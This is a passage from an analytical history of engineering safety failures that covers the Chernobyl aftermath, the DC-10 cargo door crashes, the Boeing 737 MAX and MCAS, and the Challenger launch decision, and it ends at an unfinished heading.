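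Western reporting was sometimes badly wrong. On 29 April the American agency UPI reported that some 2,000 people had died, relying on an unidentified woman in Kiev. A few days later the New York Post reported a mass grave with 15,000 bodies. The head of the US arms control agency called the Soviet figure of two deaths preposterous, but it was about right at the time. The official toll later reached 31. Wilson and his co-author, writing for the Sakharov Foundation, thought it should include several more deaths. They also calculated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the fallout would eventually cause 20,000 to 30,000 cancers worldwide. Because those cancers would develop later, they don't justify the early reports of thousands already dead.

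On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, spoke about the accident on television for the first time. He accused Western governments and media of running an unrestrained anti-Soviet campaign and telling a mountain of lies. The invented death tolls supported his accusation but did not justify dismissing all Western criticism, because the critics were right about the reactor's design. *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (1986), an interview with Zhores Medvedev, who had reported the Kyshtym explosion, begins with a question about Western charges that the design was primitive or faulty.

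### Blaming the staff

By the summer of 1986 the Soviet government had become much more open with foreign experts. In August its delegation to the meeting in Vienna presented *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), a report by the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy. Its detail impressed Wilson, who attended. But the authorities kept the report secret at home, and a delegate had removed about six pages on contamination to the north-east. According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Legasov later told the Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth."

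The Soviet delegation attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. It acknowledged the void effect but did not mention the control rods. In June, two official meetings led by Aleksandrov had paid little attention to calculations implicating the design and attributed the accident entirely to staff errors. Aleksandrov directed the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor he was judging.

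Western analysts then tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain such a sudden power surge and suggested the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. That July, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each, but no designer stood trial with them.

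INSAG-7 corrected several of the charges against the staff.

| The 1986 account | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Switching off the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it and did; it did not affect the accident |
| A shutdown signal that the staff blocked would have saved the reactor | The procedures required the block at low power; the signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
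| The staff let the margin fall too low | They did, but probably did not know its value, and nobody had told them that the emergency system depended on it |

The IAEA's advisers called it reprehensible that the staff had changed the test plan on the spot while the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. They used the same word for the designers' failure to correct a defect they had long known about. Dyatlov thought even this version was unfair. In the trade magazine NEI, he disputed its claim that the high flow of water had brought the coolant close to boiling at the bottom of the core, an error he said he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

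The staff at Chernobyl took a serious risk believing that the shutdown button would stop the reactor, although the designers had evidence that it might not.

### Changes to the remaining reactors

Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced the main technical changes to the other RBMKs. They could act this quickly because engineers had already proposed many of the changes. The first measures added absorbers to the core to weaken the void effect and prevented staff from raising the control rods so far that an emergency shutdown would initially increase power. The minimum reactivity margin rose from the equivalent of 15 control rods to 30.

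Later changes included richer fuel and new rods without the column of water below the graphite. Fully inserting the rods now took 12 seconds instead of 18, and 24 additional fast-acting rods could reduce reactivity by more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds. New rules forbade steady running below 700 megawatts, and bypassing the emergency system now required two keys. The IAEA's advisers relied largely on Soviet assurances for these details. They warned that the benefit of the richer fuel would disappear if plants used it to keep fuel in the reactor longer.

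The other three reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and Ukraine shut the last of them in December 2000. Lithuania closed both reactors at Ignalina, the second in 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia still runs several RBMKs.

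## The DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX: incomplete measures after a first accident

The Soviet designers kept the RBMK's defects from the people who ran it, but a first accident exposed the defect in each of two American airliners, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each case, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, agreed that something had to change but chose only a partial fix. A second DC-10 lost its cargo door 21 months later, and a second MAX crashed after little more than four months, bringing the death toll from each defect to 346.

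### How the DC-10's door could seem locked

The DC-10, a three-engine wide-body airliner, entered service in 1971. Its cargo doors opened outwards, so in flight the air inside pushed against them and only the latches held them shut. To latch a door, a motor turned hooks around fixed spools on the door frame. Once the hooks had turned far enough, pressure on the door could not push them back. If they stopped short, the force passed back through the mechanism to two bolts that were too weak to withstand it.

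After the motor had run, a worker outside pulled down a handle, which moved lock pins into place and closed a small vent in the door. The designers assumed that if the hooks had stopped short, the handle would not go down, so the vent would stay open and the aircraft could not build up a dangerous pressure. But the linkage was too weak to guarantee this. According to the FAA's later account of lessons from the accidents, even with the pins out of place, the handle could go down, the vent could close, and the cockpit warning light could go out.

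Losing a cargo door in flight could destroy a DC-10. The air in the cargo hold escaped at once while the cabin above was still at full pressure. The vents between the two were too small to equalize the pressure, so the cabin floor buckled downwards. The cables that worked the tail controls and the rear engine ran through the beams of that floor.

Douglas had seen this happen on the ground in 1970, when a badly latched door blew open during a pressure test and the floor collapsed. The company added the vent to the door but did not change the floor.

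On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973). The board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order changes to aircraft. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables. The crew steered partly by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived. They were lucky the aircraft was lightly loaded, because a fuller cabin would have put more weight on the floor.

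The NTSB recommended making it impossible to close the handle and vent unless the lock pins were in place. It also recommended protecting the floor against a sudden loss of pressure in the hold.

### Applegate's memo

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the division of General Dynamics that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors for Douglas. On 27 June 1972 he wrote a memo to his superior, J. B. Hurt. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as calling it "inevitable" that cargo doors would come open during the next 20 years, and saying that this would "usually result in the loss of the airplane". He complained that successive changes had made the door less safe. But he mainly asked that Convair's top management press Douglas to change the floor, since no latch could be relied on for 20 years.

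Applegate also had his company's interests in mind. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, he believed Douglas was setting Convair up to take the blame if anything went wrong.

Hurt did not dispute the facts, but replied that if Convair raised the problem, it might have to pay for all or much of the repair. Senior managers discussed the memo and decided not to approach Douglas. Nobody told the FAA either, since Convair's contract left dealings with the regulator to Douglas.

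Convair's silence is closer to the amoral calculator than anything at Vajont or Three Mile Island. The managers understood the warning, accepted it and kept quiet because of the cost. But Hurt was concerned with how the two companies would split the bill, and the managers were not weighing the cost of the repair against the lives it would save. If each company expects that whoever raises the problem first will have to pay, neither may propose a repair, even one that would save both of them money. Applegate had argued that the repair might well cost less than the damages for one planeload of passengers, and nobody seems to have answered him. Heavier penalties might not have helped, because Convair kept quiet out of fear of liability.

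### The gentleman's agreement

The FAA normally deals with a serious defect by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that gives every owner a deadline for modifying the aircraft. Its staff drafted one after Windsor. But John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, made what people later called a gentleman's agreement with Jackson McGowen, who ran Douglas's aircraft division. Douglas would instead send the airlines service bulletins, which are non-binding instructions from a manufacturer. One bulletin called for a support plate to stop workers forcing the handle down, and another for thicker wiring to the motor that closed the latches.

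This arrangement was defensible at the time because nobody had died, the trouble seemed to lie in one mechanism, and the remedy looked simple. Many airlines made the changes and retrained their ground staff. But the encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* gives a less flattering reason for the choice. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. A public directive would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival three-engined airliner. The FAA now calls the arrangement unprecedented for an urgent safety problem of this size.

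The agreement also dealt only with the door. None of the bulletins called for measures to protect the floor, although the ground test and the Windsor accident had both shown that it could collapse if the door failed.

### Paris

On 3 March 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 took off from Orly airport in Paris for London. A strike at British Airways had filled it with passengers from other flights. At about 11,000 feet the rear cargo door tore off. The floor above it collapsed, six passengers fell out with their seats, and the control cables to the tail snapped. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

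French investigators found that the door had no support plate, although Douglas had recorded fitting one before delivery. Someone had also adjusted the lock pins wrongly, so the handle went down without unusual force. The man who closed the door noticed nothing wrong. Ground staff could check the pins through a window in the door, but nobody did, and the investigators conceded that the window was too small to make the check easy.

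The false record weakens the usual criticism of the gentleman's agreement. A directive would have required the airline to fit the plate, but the paperwork already showed it in place, so a directive would have helped only if it had led someone to open the door and look. The FAA ordered immediate changes to all DC-10 cargo doors on 6 March 1974, three days after the crash. A letter from the NTSB (1974) shows that this time the FAA also sent inspectors to check that airlines had complied. The FAA then amended its permanent directive four times, with the last amendment taking effect in December 1975, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975).

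A vented or stronger floor, which Applegate had wanted, would probably have saved the aircraft despite the faulty door. The French inquiry said that the risks had been evident since Windsor and that no one had effectively corrected them. It recommended binding directives whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". In 1975 the FAA also required changes to the floors of wide-body airliners.

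### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017. To compete with the Airbus A320neo, Boeing had put larger engines on a design from the 1960s because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

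MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. To keep it from restarting, they had to turn off the stabilizer's motor with two cut-out switches and then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

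Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Skipping that training was easier to justify if MCAS seemed too minor for pilots to need to know about. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed.

### Concerns inside Boeing

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of what Boeing knew. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but it quotes many of Boeing's own documents.

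In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the stabilizer moved on its own, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of telling the FAA about it. The project's chief engineer, Michael Teal, said he first learned of the test in 2020 while preparing for his interview with the committee.

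In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so that it could move the stabilizer about four times as far in a single activation. In June of that year an employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down at once. Another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety problem. His colleague did not think so, except that a pilot fighting the system could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is roughly what happened on the Lion Air flight.

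In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, found in a simulator that MCAS acted over a wider range of speeds than he had thought. He told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He did not correct the mistake, and in January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on required pilot training.

Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. The 2016 exchanges support only part of this. Someone asked the right question, and a colleague answered confidently but wrongly, apparently in good faith. Forkner's case is different because he knew by then that the FAA's understanding was wrong.

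### Certification by the manufacturer's employees

The FAA relies on manufacturers to do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, employees paid by Boeing check the company's designs and tests against FAA rules on the agency's behalf.

In written answers printed by the US House of Representatives (2020), the FAA said that delegating work to the manufacturer lets its own staff concentrate on critical or novel features. This is sensible, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and no regulator has the resources to repeat all their work, but it depends on someone recognising which features are critical. Boeing had given some FAA officials an opaque description of MCAS and others only a limited one. The agency did not get a full picture of the system, or analyse it in detail, until January 2019, after the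 first crash.

The representatives also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied reported undue pressure. The FAA's own engineers had limited influence because their managers sometimes overruled them. The best-documented dispute over the MAX was about protecting its rudder cables from engine debris, and there is little evidence that anyone inside the FAA warned about MCAS before certification.

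### Lion Air and the bulletin

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that a replacement sensor was reading 21 degrees too high, according to a paper released by the Senate Commerce Committee. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had developed the same fault the previous evening, but that crew turned off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. As with the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, both sides could cite the earlier event, either as evidence that the fault was dangerous or as evidence that pilots could deal with it.

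Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves when it should not. Unlike in 1972, the FAA used its binding power, but it used that power to mandate a procedure.

Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft. It explained to Congress that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabilizer mattered more than diagnosing its cause. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, arguing that pilots needed to understand how MCAS used the sensor because the signs of this failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The directive also required no training.

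Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. Most MAX pilots had not heard of the system before, so they could hardly have reported it through confidential incident reporting. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union representing American Airlines pilots. They said that the trained pilot was part of the system, and they expected to have new software in about six weeks. One of the union's officials replied that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

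### The FAA's estimate

In December 2018 the FAA calculated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. Its method multiplies several factors, including the number of aircraft, how often the fault is expected to occur, the chance that it leads to a crash, and the number of deaths per crash. For the MAX, the FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed the other 99 would react within ten seconds, despite a "cacophony" of alarms. The FAA also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

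The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Since the FAA expected one crew in 100 to fail, it must have expected about 1,540 dangerous activations.

The House committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, so 15.4 crashes over that life would be 0.51 a year, or about one every two years. Good Morning America gives about 45 years, which would make the rate 0.34 a year, or about one every three years. Either rate would be very high for a modern airliner. The FAA's rules call for at least a directive when the expected number of crashes exceeds 0.02.

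These rates are averages over the life of a large fleet, but by March 2019 airlines had only 387 MAXs. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet flew about 115 aircraft-years between the two accidents, so the estimate implied a chance of about 1.2 per cent that another MAX would crash in that time. This low risk is the best argument for letting the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA expected the new version by July 2019.

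By the same calculation, the chance of a crash by the time of the Lion Air accident was less than 2 per cent, since the fleet had flown no more than about 170 aircraft-years. The crash might be explained by bad luck or by pilots knowing less before the directive, but it was also evidence that something in the estimate was too optimistic. The weakest assumption was that one crew in 100 would fail, because a small change in that number makes a large difference to the result. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give 154 crashes.

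Nobody had measured that number. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that when he needed such a number for a different analysis, he asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers, and settled on one in 100 as reasonable. He said the process "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". A National Academies of Sciences panel that Congress asked to review the method found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in it and no formal training. The panel recommended that the FAA learn from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose approach grew out of Rasmussen's study. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

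### Why the MAX kept flying

When the estimate became public in December 2019, the FAA's new head, Stephen Dickson, defended the decision not to ground the fleet. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. Dickson also told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause at the time. The FAA added in writing that the estimate was just one of several tools and that it would never accept further accidents without acting. The agency had issued its directive and decided on a redesign before anyone calculated the estimate.

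The House committee did not accept this, pointing out that the FAA had said in written answers that it knew, soon after the Lion Air crash, that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. The committee also could not establish which FAA leaders had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he was not familiar with its details. He was not troubled by the list of problems with MCAS because the cockpit was designed to rely on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 the FAA described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

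Vaughan's theory explains much of this. In December, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation listing tests and analyses of MCAS that it had not repeated after the 2016 redesign. It concluded that none of these omissions broke a rule, and an unfinished FAA review reached the same conclusion two months later. Officials were asking whether Boeing had complied with the rules, and it apparently had.

### Ethiopian 302

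On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The angle-of-attack sensor had failed soon after take-off. The crew turned off the stabilizer motor, as the directive required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

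The dispute over this accident still partly reflects Boeing's emphasis on the pilots. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, and *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX* (Hamilton, 2022) describes the US board's response. The board agreed that MCAS had played a central part but thought that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew had, for instance, left the engines at high power, which made the wheel harder to turn. The criticism of the report is fair, but it is a weak defence of the directive, which had to work for ordinary crews under stress.

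Other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Airlines could not fly it again in the United States until November 2020. The FAA required new software, revised procedures, wiring changes and a sensor test. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading.

### What was wrong with the partial fixes

Regulators often have to choose an interim measure. Grounding a fleet costs airlines and passengers a great deal, and most directives for crews to take extra care until a repair is ready go unreported because nothing further happens. These two cases do not mean that the FAA should ground every aircraft with a known defect.

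Both fixes, however, relied on a person to catch the fault, and neither changed what would happen if that person failed. On the DC-10, a worker had to latch the door properly. On the MAX, a pilot had to recognise the failure within seconds. Douglas could have made the floor survive the loss of a door, and Boeing could have made MCAS ignore a single faulty sensor. Both changes would have taken longer, which was a reason to adopt an interim measure but not to trust one that nobody had tested.

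Boeing and the FAA could also have checked the assumption about pilots cheaply, by putting a few dozen airline crews in simulators and giving them the Lion Air fault without warning. A test of that size could not have proved that the failure rate was as low as one in 100, but it would probably have revealed a rate of one in five. One of Boeing's test pilots had already failed a similar test.

A partial fix can also make people less worried than they should be. After November 2018, anyone at the FAA who thought the MAX should stop flying had to argue that a directive already in force and a repair supposedly weeks away were not enough. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs in those five months.

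### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. Forkner was the only individual it charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

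In January 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had written that Boeing's crime might be called the deadliest corporate crime in American history, rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department proposed dropping the charge. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that in return Boeing agreed to pay $444.5 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million, and to spend $455 million on safety, quality and compliance.

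O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025 because he thought the law gave him no choice, although he said the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. Some families appealed and lost in March 2026. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports Boeing's claim that more than 60 other families had supported the deal. The appellants' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court called their challenge premature in 2023 and now calls it too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

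No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the crashes. The company has paid large sums to families, mostly in settlements, and some claims over the Ethiopian crash have gone to juries. In the third such trial, the jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### Boeing's whistleblowers

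Four months before the Lion Air crash, Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to its head that exhausted workers were making mistakes and the company should stop the production line. Boeing kept it running. Pierson has since argued that manufacturing defects contributed to the crashes. His warning about the factory was justified, but official investigators mainly blamed the sensors and MCAS, and such defects are not an established cause of the crashes.

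Other employees warned about the Boeing 787. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, said the company had punished him for reporting defects. Boeing denied it. Barnett died by suicide in March 2024 while giving evidence in his case, and Boeing settled a lawsuit by his family the following year. Sam Salehpour, an engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had threatened him after he raised concerns about gaps in the 787's fuselage. Boeing said its tests showed the aircraft was safe and that it did not tolerate retaliation.

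Employees who certify aircraft for the FAA also remain in a difficult position. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. The FAA said that one of these employees had found that a MAX did not meet the standards, and that another Boeing employee had pressed him to approve it anyway so that the company could deliver it on schedule. Later that month, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue some of the final safety certificates for its own new aircraft, a power it had taken away for the MAX in 2019.

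## The space shuttle Challenger: engineers asked to prove the launch unsafe

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing anyone when *Challenger* lifted off on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had repeatedly scorched the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but no accident had forced NASA to repair the boosters. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice a little over two hours later. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

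The fullest record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission took evidence from most of the people who had argued that evening about the launch.

### Why cold mattered

Each booster had four segments of solid fuel in steel cases, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint, the rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped channel in the next, and two rubber O-rings about 7 millimetres thick closed the gap. Putty was meant to keep hot gas off the rubber. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring tightly into the gap, with the second ring as a backup.

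In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at high pressure. The two sides of the joint bent apart, although the designers had expected them to press together. The rings therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the moving metal. Thiokol later estimated that the second ring would seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition and had little chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

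Cold made this worse because cold rubber is stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 the company squeezed a ring between two plates and moved them apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100 °F (38 °C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75 °F (24 °C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F (10 °C) it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The test left out the gas pressure that helps a ring seal, so it was mainly evidence about the backup ring.

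NASA's engineers had objected to the joint first. In 1977 Leon Ray, of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them. In December 1982 NASA formally accepted that the joint had no dependable backup and that a leak could destroy the shuttle. It then waived its requirement for a backup, and managers at both organisations kept assuming that the second ring would usually work.

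### How damage became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 1.3 millimetres. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 2.3 millimetres. A ring with 2.4 millimetres missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so the company and NASA agreed to keep flying.

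NASA officials later spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the worst erosion was a third of what a ring could survive. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman called this a misuse of the term. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. He also pointed out that the erosion formula came from fitting a curve to scattered data, some of which showed twice the predicted damage.

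One cause of the erosion was a safety test for leaks. After stacking the segments, workers pumped air between the rings, and the air blew holes in the putty. Hot gas could later pass through these holes and reach the rubber. NASA raised the test pressure anyway, because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as the pressure increased.

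Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the coldest had been in January 1985, when the joints were at 53 °F (12 °C). Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments and turned the grease behind it black. The next month, an 18-page briefing at Marshall said that cold had made such leaks more likely but called the condition acceptable. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, the briefing had become a single chart that did not mention temperature.

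In April 1985 the first ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all, and gas began to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which required his staff to deal with the problem before each flight. He then waived it for the next six flights.

### Boisjoly's memo and the seal team

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same failure happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to solve the problem. The memo did not mention cold or ask NASA to stop flying. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, his account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that his boss stamped the memo "company private".

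Thiokol set up a team, which first met on 15 August. Four days later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" but that it was safe to keep flying. This deferred the repair, and the Rogers Commission thought headquarters had heard enough to demand it before the next flight.

The team got little help from the rest of the company. In October one of its supporters, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the work "by every possible means". He came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors, but he told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

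In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to clear old problems from its tracking system. Brian Russell, a member of the seal team, asked to have the erosion problem closed, although the team had not yet solved it. He later said he did so because he was asked to. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

### The teleconference of 27 January

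The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26 °F (−3 °C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah had less than an hour to prepare their charts, according to the Online Ethics Center. At 8:45 p.m. Florida time, they began presenting the charts by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center. Lund gave their recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at least 53 °F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch.

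Mulloy did not think the data supported this limit. A flight the previous October had also leaked soot past the first ring, with its joints at 75 °F. He objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and by his own account he may have asked whether NASA would have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

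Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Utah office went off the line for about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president then decided to support the launch.

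Meanwhile, Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's rocket motor project, was arguing with Mulloy at Kennedy. McDonald said that NASA should not fly below 40 °F (4 °C), the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55 °F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much fuel insulates itself so well that even hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees.

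At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He said the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and the second would seal if the first failed. NASA had officially classed this backup as undependable three years earlier. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. About half an hour later, Mulloy and his superior telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

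### Who had to prove what

At a normal launch review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe. Lund agreed, and said he had not noticed the switch until days later. He said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

No evidence could have proved the launch unsafe. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that the shuttle had six such joints and only one failed, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers knew they had not properly tested the joint in such cold, which was a good reason to delay but not enough to predict disaster.

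The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA managers did not take this as an objection. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that ice had not caused the accident. But it thought NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

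### What the charts left out

The engineers did not make their case as well as they could have. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He relied mainly on his own inspection of the rings from two flights, at 53 °F and 75 °F, and on how much blacker the grease was after the colder one. Mulloy could answer with three ground tests at 40 to 49 °F that had caused no damage. However, workers had smoothed the putty by hand before ground tests, which they did not do before a flight.

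The discussion also compared only the flights with damaged rings, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference. The flights without damage show the pattern. The Rogers Commission counted damage between segments on all four flights with joints at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 °F (19 °C) or warmer. (One of the 20 lost its boosters at sea, so the second figure should be three of 19.)

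All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, could have caused the damage. In the commission's table, 15 flights were tested at the higher pressure. All four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the six damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 91.

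A chart of every flight would have answered Mulloy's best objection, but it would not have shown that the joint would fail, because the joints had held in the end on all those flights. By the commission's figures, *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31 °F (−1 °C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. After the accident, Thiokol calculated that the failed joint had been at only 16 °F (−9 °C), according to a US House of Representatives report.

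### One in 100 or one in 100,000

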